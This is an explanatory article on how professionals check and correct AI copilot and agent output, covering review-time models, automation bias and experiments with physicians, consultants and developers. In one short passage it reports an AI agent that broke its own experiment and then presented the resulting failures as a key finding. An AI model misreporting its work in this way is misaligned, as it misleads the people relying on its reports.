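# Human review and correction of generative AI copilot outputs in professional work

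## What it means to check a copilot's work

A copilot is a generative AI system that drafts text, code or actions for a person who works with it interactively. The person gives it a prompt, usually a typed request, and it returns a paragraph, a table, a spreadsheet formula, a computer program or a clinical note. An agent is a copilot that carries out many steps by itself and returns finished work, for example by searching the web, running code and writing up the results. People now use copilots in software, law, medicine, translation and business. Because the output is sometimes wrong, the person who receives it has to decide whether it is good enough to use.

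In user review, a person checks one output against what they wanted, then accepts, repairs or rejects it. This is narrower than evaluating a whole AI system, which developers do with benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and organisations do with algorithmic audits. A model that does well on a benchmark can still give an accountant a wrong total, so the accountant has to check the total itself.

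### The prompt-response-audit cycle

*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023), an early and still useful paper from Microsoft Research, describes work with a copilot as a cycle. The user starts with an intent, which is what they want the output to achieve, including anything the prompt leaves unsaid. They turn the intent into a prompt, the copilot generates a response, and they compare the response with the intent. The paper calls this comparison an audit. If the response is right, the cycle ends. If it contains a mistake, the user repairs it directly or tries a new prompt. If the user finds that the intent itself was wrong, they revise it and usually repeat the cycle.

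In one of their examples, a user asks a spreadsheet copilot to "calculate average monthly sales", and it responds with a line of code that divides the sales column by 12. Suppose a manager makes this request about a table with one row per shop and a column for last year's sales. For a shop that sold £240,000, the code gives an average of £20,000. The output is right if every shop traded all year.

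Suppose one shop opened in September and sold £80,000 by the end of December. The formula gives it £6,667 a month, although it averaged £20,000 in the months it was open. The arithmetic is correct and the code follows the prompt, but the manager wanted to compare the shops, and the figure is wrong for that purpose. The manager can correct that row by hand or ask again for sales divided by months of trading.

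The corrected table shows both shops at £20,000. The manager may then remember that the purpose was to decide how many extra staff each shop needs in December. The copilot's second answer contains no mistake, but the manager has to make a different request because a yearly average cannot settle that question.

A user who finds a mistake also has to work out what kind it is, because the next step depends on it. The system may have misinterpreted the request, or it may have interpreted it correctly but carried it out badly, for example by using the wrong column. Gordon and colleagues note that, depending on the diagnosis, the user may rewrite the prompt, work on the faulty output or give up on the copilot for that task. Each round can also change the user's idea of what the copilot is good for. A manager who has seen the copilot get the September shop wrong will look for part-year rows next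 time.

Gordon and colleagues introduced the word "co-audit" for tool-assisted review of AI output. A co-audit tool is any tool that helps a person check that output. It need not contain any AI, so an ordinary debugger for spreadsheet formulas qualifies. One tool they describe translates the generated code back into short steps in English. For the sales request, the second step reads "Column sales divided by 12", so a manager who knows no Python can see the 12 and object to it. The "co" refers to the tool's support of the human. Gordon and colleagues rejected another reading, in which human and AI audit their work together as partners, because such metaphors can mislead. Their paper also lists ten design principles for co-audit tools.

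### Why a mistake depends on intent

Gordon and colleagues define a mistake as any part of a response that does not match the user's intent. This includes hallucinations (statements that make no sense or depart from the source material), faulty arithmetic, broken code, a picture of a hand with six fingers, and a summary that leaves out something important.

A reviewer who measures the output against the prompt can miss problems the prompt didn't cover, although this check is simpler because the prompt is in writing. In the September case, the formula would pass this check because the manager never mentioned shops with a short year. Measuring against the facts has a similar weakness, since a contract summary can be true in every sentence and still fail the client if it omits the expiry date.

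The definition by intent has drawbacks. Only the user knows the intent in full, so a colleague or software can check the output only against what the user has spelled out. In creative work, whether something counts as a mistake may be a matter of taste. Users also do not always know what they want until they have seen a draft, as the December staffing question showed.

Checking a colleague's work raises some of the same problems as checking a copilot's, but the reviewer has more to go on. Someone who reads a human-written summary has an idea of what the author was trying to do, whether the author meant well, and which mistakes people tend to make, such as unsupported claims or too much weight on a favourite point. AI errors have no motive for a reader to infer. Gordon and colleagues added that factual correctness and faithfulness to the source need more attention in AI output than in human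 writing.

When a colleague wrote the draft, the reviewer can also ask them about it. The colleague can often explain why they did it that way, and the two can sort out any misunderstanding of the assignment. When a copilot wrote the draft, the reviewer may be the first person to try to understand it. The copilot will explain the draft on request, but the reviewer has to check that explanation too.

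The typical errors have changed since 2023. After early use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. In Mollick's view, these gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer come from simple errors and hallucinations. This is one experienced user's impression, but concrete cases fit it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how the research group Epoch AI had agents attempt some of its staff's work. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it limited the models' text so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The 22% figure was accurate, so checking it against the data would not have exposed the mistake. A reviewer had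 to ask why the runs had failed.

### How tasks differ

Some outputs need far more checking than others. Gordon and colleagues proposed a preliminary list of dimensions that affect how much checking is needed, and the table below applies six of them to two imaginary tasks. One is to produce a picture for a slide in an internal presentation, and the other is to write a program of several hundred lines that analyses sales data to help a company decide which shops to close.

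| Dimension | Picture for a slide | Analysis for closing shops |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of detection | Most faults show at a glance | Faults come to light only through close reading and comparison with other sources |
| Cost of error | Slight embarrassment | The company closes a profitable shop |
| Frequency of checking | A quick look at every version | A thorough check before the figures go to the board |
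| Definition of a right answer | Many pictures would do, and taste decides | Many programs would do, but the figures are either right or wrong |
| User's expertise | Almost anyone can judge | The user needs to know both the code and the business |
| Scale | One image | Hundreds of lines, and more with each further question |

The harm an error does depends on how people use the output, which may not be clear from the output itself. A faulty formula does little harm in an exploratory analysis that nobody builds on, but it can be catastrophic if a major business decision relies on it. Gordon and colleagues point out that this makes it difficult for software to estimate the harm automatically.

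An answer can be slow to check even when it is clear what counts as correct. There are many correct ways to write a program that sorts a list, and a reviewer can prove whether a given program works, but doing so may take a lot of effort. The quality of an essay cannot be proved in this way, though an experienced editor may see within a minute that it is not good enough.

A draft that an expert can check easily may be nearly impossible for someone else to check. Gordon and colleagues quote a commentator who found that OpenAI's Code Interpreter, a 2023 data analysis tool, had made several logical mistakes "that only an expert could have caught". Confidence also seems to matter. Michael Hilton, who brought a code-generating model into a software engineering class, observed that self-confident students accepted or rejected its suggestions decisively, while less confident students got stuck trying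 to understand bad ones. This anecdote comes from a single class, but it suggests that some users can take longer with a poor draft than with no draft.

Frequency and scale affect how much time a reviewer can give each check. A check on every small output has to be as light as a spelling checker or people will not put up with it, though a check at a milestone can go deeper. Scale is harder to handle because a copilot can produce ten times as much text, but its user has no more time to read it.

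### From suggestions to finished work

When GitHub Copilot came out in mid-2021, it offered developers short completions as they typed, often a single line. A developer could read each suggestion before moving to the next. ChatGPT brought longer answers to the public in late 2022. In 2023, Microsoft announced a copilot for its office programs, and OpenAI released Code Interpreter.

The agents of 2026 return much larger pieces of work. In September, Gradle, which makes a tool for building software, published a comparison of two agents working on a bug in its documentation system. One agent changed the faulty code and wrote a new test for the change. The test failed because a setting was missing, so the agent added the setting and reran the test, which passed. It also reran an older test to check that nothing else had changed. The work took 39 command-line calls and left the changes ready for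 a person to review. In many software projects, the next step would be a pull request, a proposed code change that others can review before it becomes part of the project.

Agents also do office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records and drafts summaries of its own research. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

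Reviewers therefore usually check an agent's work at the end, whereas the programmer in 2021 looked at each line before anything else depended on it. If the agent divided by 12 in its first few minutes, every later chart and recommendation may depend on the result, and the finished report may not mention the division.

### How reliable the drafts are now

The best current evidence on everyday professional work comes from Epoch AI, which grades agents by hand against the standard it sets for its own employees. On 17 November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard. The six included the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results, so even the best benchmark scores did not guarantee acceptable work.

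In an earlier round of testing in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The leading models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, but fell short on tasks that required broader judgement.

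Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with an average score of 65%, which means that their output met 65% of the requirements on Epoch's grading sheet. These may have been the easier requirements. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs had a human submitted it, and that someone still has to find and fix each mistake. The test is small and reflects one organisation's standards. Real users can also go several rounds with a copilot, which Epoch's rules did not allow, so the scores describe a draft as it first reaches a reviewer.

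In software, the results depend heavily on whose code the agent is working on. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for web applications, and it succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%). *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) reports a resolution rate of 38.8% for the same model on ten tasks from companies' private code. Both sets are small and their tasks differ, so the gap is only a rough indication of how much the codebase matters. Part of the gap probably arises because every company has its own rules about matters like billing and tax, and its own ways of writing code, which a staff engineer would take for granted and might never put in a prompt.

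A newer comparison, from 26 November, ranks the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared models on 206 tasks from fields including law, finance, biology and chip design. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. A team that chose its copilot by the overall ranking could therefore get one that is weak at the team's own work.

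Epoch dropped a basic chart-making exercise from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, but someone still has to catch the few bad charts.

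## Deciding how much to check

A reviewer who spends longer checking a copilot's draft finds more mistakes but uses up more of the time the copilot saved. How long to spend depends on how often the copilot is wrong, how hard its mistakes are to find, and how much harm they would do if missed.

### Why review time limits the saving

OpenAI published a simple version of the calculation along with a benchmark of professional tasks. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, compared AI output with the work of experts in 44 occupations and estimated how much time an expert would save by trying the AI first. In their scenario, the expert waits for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft is not good enough. The expected time is:

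waiting time + review time + (chance of failure × time to do the task by hand)

On 220 tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work by hand and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes to produce a draft, and graders preferred its draft to a human expert's work 39% of the time. If the other 61% count as failures that the expert must redo by hand, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working without GPT-5. Counting only GPT-5's drafting time would give a speedup of about 90 times, because it leaves out the time spent on review and redoing failed drafts.

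With these figures, trying the AI saves time on average only if more than about 28% of its drafts are good enough. GPT-4o, an older model with a win rate of 12.5%, would have made the experts slower. Asking GPT-5 again after a failed draft raises the speedup to 1.39, because each attempt takes under two hours and has a 39% chance of saving almost seven. Repeated attempts with GPT-4o would slow the experts further.

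The formula understates the speedup in one respect, because a draft can lose to an expert's version and still be usable. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing drafts, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only that 29%, the speedup would be about 2.2. But the formula leaves out the time spent writing the prompt and the harm from a catastrophic mistake. It also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad draft.

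If an expert reviews every draft, better drafts can save only so much time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates the limit from OpenAI's figures. Even if every draft were perfect, the expert would still spend about 113 minutes waiting and reviewing, making the work 3.6 times as fast as doing it by hand. An instant model would raise this only to 3.7 times. Models have improved a lot since GPT-5, but to get past this limit an expert has to review faster or check less.

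### When a check pays for itself

OpenAI's formula takes the review time as given. Lijo, an independent researcher, treats it as a choice, using a theory of search that B. O. Koopman worked out for the US Navy in the 1940s. The model has four quantities, with all times in minutes:

- q is the share of drafts that contain a mistake.
- k is the average time it takes to find a mistake that is there.
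- R is the time it takes to repair a mistake.
- c is the time that a mistake costs later if it escapes.

An escaped defect is a mistake that is still in the work when the user hands it over. Its cost c includes the time people spend tracing it and undoing its effects, and these people are often not the ones who checked the work.

Lijo assumes that a user who has not yet found a mistake is equally likely to find it in each minute of checking. After V minutes, the chance of having found it is 1 − e^(−V/k), where k is the average number of minutes needed to find a mistake. If k is 5, the user finds 63% of mistakes within five minutes and 86% within ten.

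The first minute of checking finds a mistake with a probability of roughly q/k, because the draft has to contain one and the user has to come across it. Finding it saves c − R minutes, since the user avoids the later cost but has to make the repair. The first minute is therefore worth spending if q(c − R)/k is greater than 1. This gives a threshold error rate, which Lijo writes as q†:

q† = k / (c − R)

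If the copilot is wrong less often than this, checking costs more than it saves. If it is wrong more often, the user should carry on until another minute is no longer worth it. The return on each minute falls as the check goes on, because the user has probably already found the mistake if there was one. After V minutes the return has shrunk by a factor of e^(−V/k), and it reaches break-even at:

V = k × ln(q / q†)

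Here ln is the natural logarithm. In Lijo's example, a mistake takes 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if it is missed. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. A copilot that is wrong 10% of the time warrants a check of about 12 minutes. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the check should take about 50 seconds, which saves only four seconds per draft on average compared with not checking.

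A user who always checks for the best length of time misses mistakes in 0.85% of drafts, whether the copilot is wrong 10% of the time or 1%. As the copilot improves, the user spends less time checking, which cancels out the gain in accuracy. A better copilot therefore saves time but doesn't reduce the share of mistakes that get through until its error rate falls below the threshold.

Making mistakes easier to find improves both speed and quality. Suppose that links to the source documents cut k from 5 minutes to 2.5. The threshold falls to 0.42%, so half as many mistakes go unnoticed. The best check for the copilot that is wrong 10% of the time also shortens from 12 minutes to 8.

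### The cost of trusting a copilot too much

Users rarely know q, and a run of good drafts can easily make them underestimate it. The table applies Lijo's formulas to a copilot that is wrong 10% of the time, using the same input times as before. The results are in average minutes per draft.

| Error rate the user believes | Checking | Repairs | Later cost | Total | Escaped defects per 1,000 drafts |
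|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 25.4 | 0.8 |
| 10% (correct) | 12.3 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 18.3 | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 85 |
| 0% (no check) | 0 | 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 100 |

A user who believes the error rate is 1% finishes each draft about 12 minutes sooner than one who knows the true rate, so a study that measured only time would rate that user as more productive. But ten times as many mistakes get past review, and counting them turns the time saved into a net loss of over 33 minutes per draft. A user who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses much less, only seven minutes.

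A manager deciding whether a team should use a copilot may not know what an escaped defect costs. Lijo suggests working out the cost at which the decision would change. This break-even defect cost is the time saved per task divided by the number of extra escaped defects per task. If a copilot saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, the break-even cost is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes. The copilot is then worth using if a typical escaped defect costs the organisation less than ten hours.

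Lijo applied this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took an average of 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. At the break-even point, a wrong answer does as much harm as losing about 47 minutes of work. A wrong recommendation to a client would very likely do more harm than that.

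### How many clean drafts it takes to stop

The user can stop checking if the copilot's error rate is below the threshold, but they first need evidence that it is. If the error rate were exactly at the threshold of 0.85%, there would be a 5% chance that 352 drafts in a row were all correct. A user who thoroughly audits 352 drafts and finds nothing wrong can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below the threshold. If they find a mistake, they need to audit more drafts to reach the same confidence.

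Fewer audits are needed when an escaped defect wastes less time. If it wastes one hour instead of ten, the threshold rises to 10%, and 29 clean drafts are enough.

The audited drafts have to come from the kind of work that the user wants to stop checking. The gap between Claude Fable 5.1's results on Ruby on Rails tasks and on companies' private code suggests that a good record on other work is weak evidence. A new version of the copilot may also have a different error rate, which would make the old audits weak evidence too.

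A user who stops checking also stops learning how good the copilot is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a theoretical result by De Véricourt and Gurkan that people who supervise a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are, partly because they do not experiment enough.

### Where the assumptions matter

Lijo's formulas assume that a draft contains at most one mistake that matters, that repairs introduce no new mistakes, and that the user never judges a correct passage to be wrong. They also assume that the user decides in advance how long to check and reads for the full time. If the user stops at the first mistake instead, the share of escaped defects is no longer constant. It is 0.84% when the copilot is wrong 2% of the time and 0.60% when it is wrong 30% of the time, so a better copilot leads to slightly more escaped defects.

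The logarithmic rule for checking time depends on the assumption of a steady search. Lijo found that it failed both when mistakes get easier to find as the check goes on and when they get harder. The result about over-trust, however, holds for any pattern of search. Lijo proved that a user who underestimates the error rate never takes longer to check, and never lets fewer mistakes through, than one who estimates it correctly.

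k is also fixed in the model, which is doubtful for human reviewers because people tend to miss more of what they rarely see. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators looking for targets in images missed a larger share of them when targets were rarer. In one condition, where 10% of the images contained a target, they missed more than half of the targets. If rarity has the same effect on someone checking drafts, k will rise as the copilot improves. Doubling k to 10 minutes doubles both the threshold and the share of escaped defects, so a better copilot could leave more mistakes in the finished work.

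Some mistakes never turn up, however long the user looks. In the sales example, a manager who has forgotten that one shop opened in September could reread the division by 12 repeatedly and find nothing wrong. The steady search assumes that the user will eventually find every mistake. Where that is false, more time on the same check is worth less than the formula implies, and the user would do better to consult other information, such as a list of opening dates.

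### Tests on AI reviewers and on people

Lijo tested part of the model in an experiment, but the reviewers were AI systems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs that each contained nine financial figures, and Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up the correct figures one at a time. In its prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes spent and each missed error as 600 minutes lost. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worth doing if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

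When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But in 96% of reviews, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine, whereas under the formula lookups should increase gradually. At an error rate of 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 10% and above, the reviewer checked everything in every review, and no errors escaped.

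Lijo then gave the reviewer drafts with a 30% error rate and a prompt that gave the rate as 3%. In 29 of 40 reviews, the reviewer looked up nothing. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. By the prompt's time estimates, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per draft and caused 135 minutes of lost time later. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

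This is good evidence about AI reviewers that receive explicit costs, at least for one model and one kind of document. A person checking a draft seldom has such numbers.

Experiments with people support the general idea that how much they check depends on the effort involved and the reward for being right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people in total solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's explanation was easier to check, and also when a correct answer earned them more money. In Lijo's terms, they checked more when k was lower or c was higher.

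Higher stakes do not always solve the problem. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice less often when money depended on their answers, but access to the advice made them less likely to be correct whether or not money was at stake.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* is the closest test with human participants of what happens when the AI improves. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and paid them a bonus for accuracy. Some received recommendations from an algorithm that was right about 85% of the time, and others from one that was right about 75% of the time. They knew these figures and had practised with feedback. Recruiters with the more accurate algorithm spent less time on each application, put in less effort, and made less accurate decisions.

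Lijo's basic model doesn't predict that last result, because a user who knows the error rate should do no worse with a better tool. All-or-nothing checking could explain it. Suppose a full check is worth doing only if the error rate is above 4.5%. If a copilot is wrong 10% of the time, the user fully checks every draft and catches every mistake. If the error rate is 4%, the user checks nothing, so 4% of the drafts go out with a mistake. Dell'Acqua's own mathematical model is similar, since the recruiter either makes the effort to get the decision right or follows the algorithm.

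The recruiters chose between two options rather than repairing generated drafts, so the result may not fully carry over to copilots. The study also compared too few accuracy levels to show whether people's checking time follows a logarithmic curve. Lijo's prediction that the share of escaped defects stays constant remains untested on people.

### When the checker does not bear the cost

Lijo's calculation gives the best checking time for everyone affected, including whoever has to deal with an escaped defect. An employee who only gets a bonus for correct work may choose a different checking time. With Lijo's figures, checking is worthwhile for that employee only if the bonus for each correct draft is worth more than R + k/q minutes of their time. That threshold is 60 minutes if the copilot is wrong 10% of the time, and 510 minutes if it is wrong 1% of the time.

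*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) builds on work by Bastani and Cachon to prove a general version of this problem. If pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. Random spot checks don't avoid the problem, because they mostly find work that would have been correct anyway. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon explains that employees put less effort into reviewing because a careful review is unlikely to catch anything.

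As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting known mistakes in a small random share of tasks and paying a bonus for correcting them. The reward for effort then depends on how many mistakes the employer plants, so the bonus need not rise as the AI improves. But employees must not be able to tell the planted mistakes from real ones, or they will look only for the planted ones.

### METR's trials with developers

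*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known trial of AI in real programming work, but it is now mainly of historical interest because the tools it tested are from early 2025. The trial was run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by 20%.

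Checking accounted for part of the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 75% said they read every line of AI-generated code. In screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes, which is less than the 19 minutes added. Failed attempts also took time. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the code away and wrote the solution by hand.

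AI had little room to help in this setting because the developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and could do many of the tasks quickly by themselves. The projects also had strict standards, which made careful reading worthwhile.

Lijo reanalysed METR's data and found that the size of the slowdown depends on how the average is calculated. The typical task took 19% longer with AI, but total hours rose by 24%. With a statistical method better suited to so few developers, the uncertainty range for the 19% figure just includes zero. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the share of tasks that AI sped up could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

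The closest substitute for a count of escaped defects in the data is the time developers spent fixing their code after a colleague reviewed it. This was 14.9 minutes per task when AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance.

In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found signs that AI had started to save time. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the original developers (between 38% less and 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (between 15% less and 9% more). Both ranges include the possibility that AI had no effect.

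METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put others off. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR also had trouble measuring time when developers worked on something else while an agent was running. It is now redesigning the experiment.

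Other estimates try to account for the missing tasks and developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts the data and estimates a speedup of 20%, using assumptions that deliberately favour AI. METR (2026) separately analysed work that seven of its own staff did with a coding agent in January 2026, and estimated that they finished those tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. It regards this as a soft upper bound on the real benefit.

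When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been about their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Neither the time savings nor the survey answers count escaped defects, so a developer who saved time by checking less would simply appear faster.

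## Why reviewers miss errors, and how many

Researchers can measure escaped defects directly by planting mistakes in drafts and counting how many reviewers miss. One such experiment comes from primary care in the United States, where patients often message their doctors through an online portal. In some clinics, a copilot drafts the reply, and the doctor edits and sends it. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

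### The patient message experiment

Biro and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, which appeared in the journal npj Digital Medicine. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed AI drafts of replies to 18 messages from fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained errors:

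- a typo in the name of a medicine
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes

Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each of these errors. On average, each physician missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one physician corrected all four.

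Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others must have edited each one without properly correcting the error. A clinic that looked only for unedited drafts would miss these cases. In a survey afterwards, 18 of the 20 physicians said the drafts were trustworthy and 15 said they were safe to use, although 19 had sent at least one reply with an error.

The two-thirds figure is rough. When 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true share among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. A different set of four errors might have been easier or harder to find, and the physicians knew that no real patient was at risk. They all worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many of the same mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves.

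In live use, clinicians seem to be more selective. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes pilots in which clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports overall use of 19.4% among 75 health professionals in New York City. This low rate is weak evidence of careful reading, because the copilot drafted a reply to every message and 80% of the messages got no reply. Usage figures also don't measure how many errors remained in the replies clinicians sent.

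### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies of systems that predate generative AI, in which people acted on wrong advice and also overlooked problems the system had failed to flag. They may have missed the signs of an error or assumed the system was more likely to be right than they were.

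*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

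The researchers simulated the AI, and its suggestions were single categories rather than text. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* provides better evidence on generative AI, from a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six patients.

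Physicians who received the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. These averages include the three patients for whom both groups received sound recommendations. If the groups did equally well on those patients, the faulty recommendations lowered the share of correct diagnoses for the other three by about 29 percentage points.

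NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the chatbot. The course did not make them immune to bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. The trial also doesn't show how the physicians went wrong. Some may have accepted the advice without thinking, while others may have considered it carefully and found it convincing.

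### Consultants outside the frontier

The same difficulty arises with the consultants from the break-even calculation, who were faster with GPT-4 but more often wrong. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiment, which was run with 758 people from Boston Consulting Group. The "frontier" in the title is the boundary between tasks the AI does well and tasks it does badly. It is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

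On 18 tasks inside the frontier, such as thinking of ideas for a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work, worked about 25% faster and produced better answers. For the task outside the frontier, consultants had to identify which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The correct answer depended on details in the interview notes, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed.

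Of the consultants who had GPT-4 alone, 70.6% chose the right brand, compared with 84.5% of those without AI and 60% of those who had both GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting. The gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but there is no sign that the introduction helped. It may have made consultants more confident in GPT-4 without making them better at spotting its mistakes, although the experiment did not test this.

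Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us* (2026) attributes the wrong answers to consultants' tendency to trust GPT-4's analysis too much. Lijo points out that the data are also consistent with consultants knowing that GPT-4 might be wrong but checking very little because they had little to lose from a wrong answer in an experiment. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to vary the stakes or tell people how often the AI fails at the task. The percentages are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old.

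### Confidence and critical thinking

Workers also report less checking when they trust AI more. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The respondents gave 936 examples of tasks they had used it for and reported thinking critically about 555 of them (59%).

Respondents who had more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task were less likely to report thinking critically, while those who had more confidence in their own ability were more likely to. Some said they had not thought critically because of time pressure, and others because they didn't know enough about the subject to improve the answer. Many respondents (114) described checking answers against outside sources, but only 23 described checking the sources the AI had cited.

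All of this is self-reported. Lee and colleagues did not examine the outputs, so the 59% is not a detection rate, and some of the other 41% may have been trivial tasks that needed no check. The survey also cannot show whether confidence causes people to check less, because people may have more confidence in AI for easy tasks, which need less thought anyway.

### Fluent wording and convincing citations

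Readers may assume that a well-written draft is accurate. In the brand experiment, graders who did not know the right answer rated each recommendation's coherence and persuasiveness from 1 to 10. Compared with consultants who did not have GPT-4, those who had it scored about a point higher, and those who also had the introduction to prompting scored about a point and a half higher.

The improvement was just as clear among wrong answers. Correct recommendations written without AI averaged 6.0. Wrong recommendations written with AI averaged about 7, by a rough calculation from Dell'Acqua and colleagues' estimates. A manager who judged the recommendations by their reasoning alone would therefore have tended to prefer the wrong ones.

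*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) found that readability also affects how much people edit. Researchers were paid to improve the abstracts of scientific papers for an imaginary conference. When they did not know who had written an abstract, they found AI-written ones more readable and changed them less. Editing them less was not necessarily a mistake, because reviewers were no less likely to accept the AI-written abstracts after editing.

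Neither experiment measured whether fluent wording makes people miss errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. A direct test would put the same mistake into a polished draft and a clumsy one and compare how many readers found it in each.

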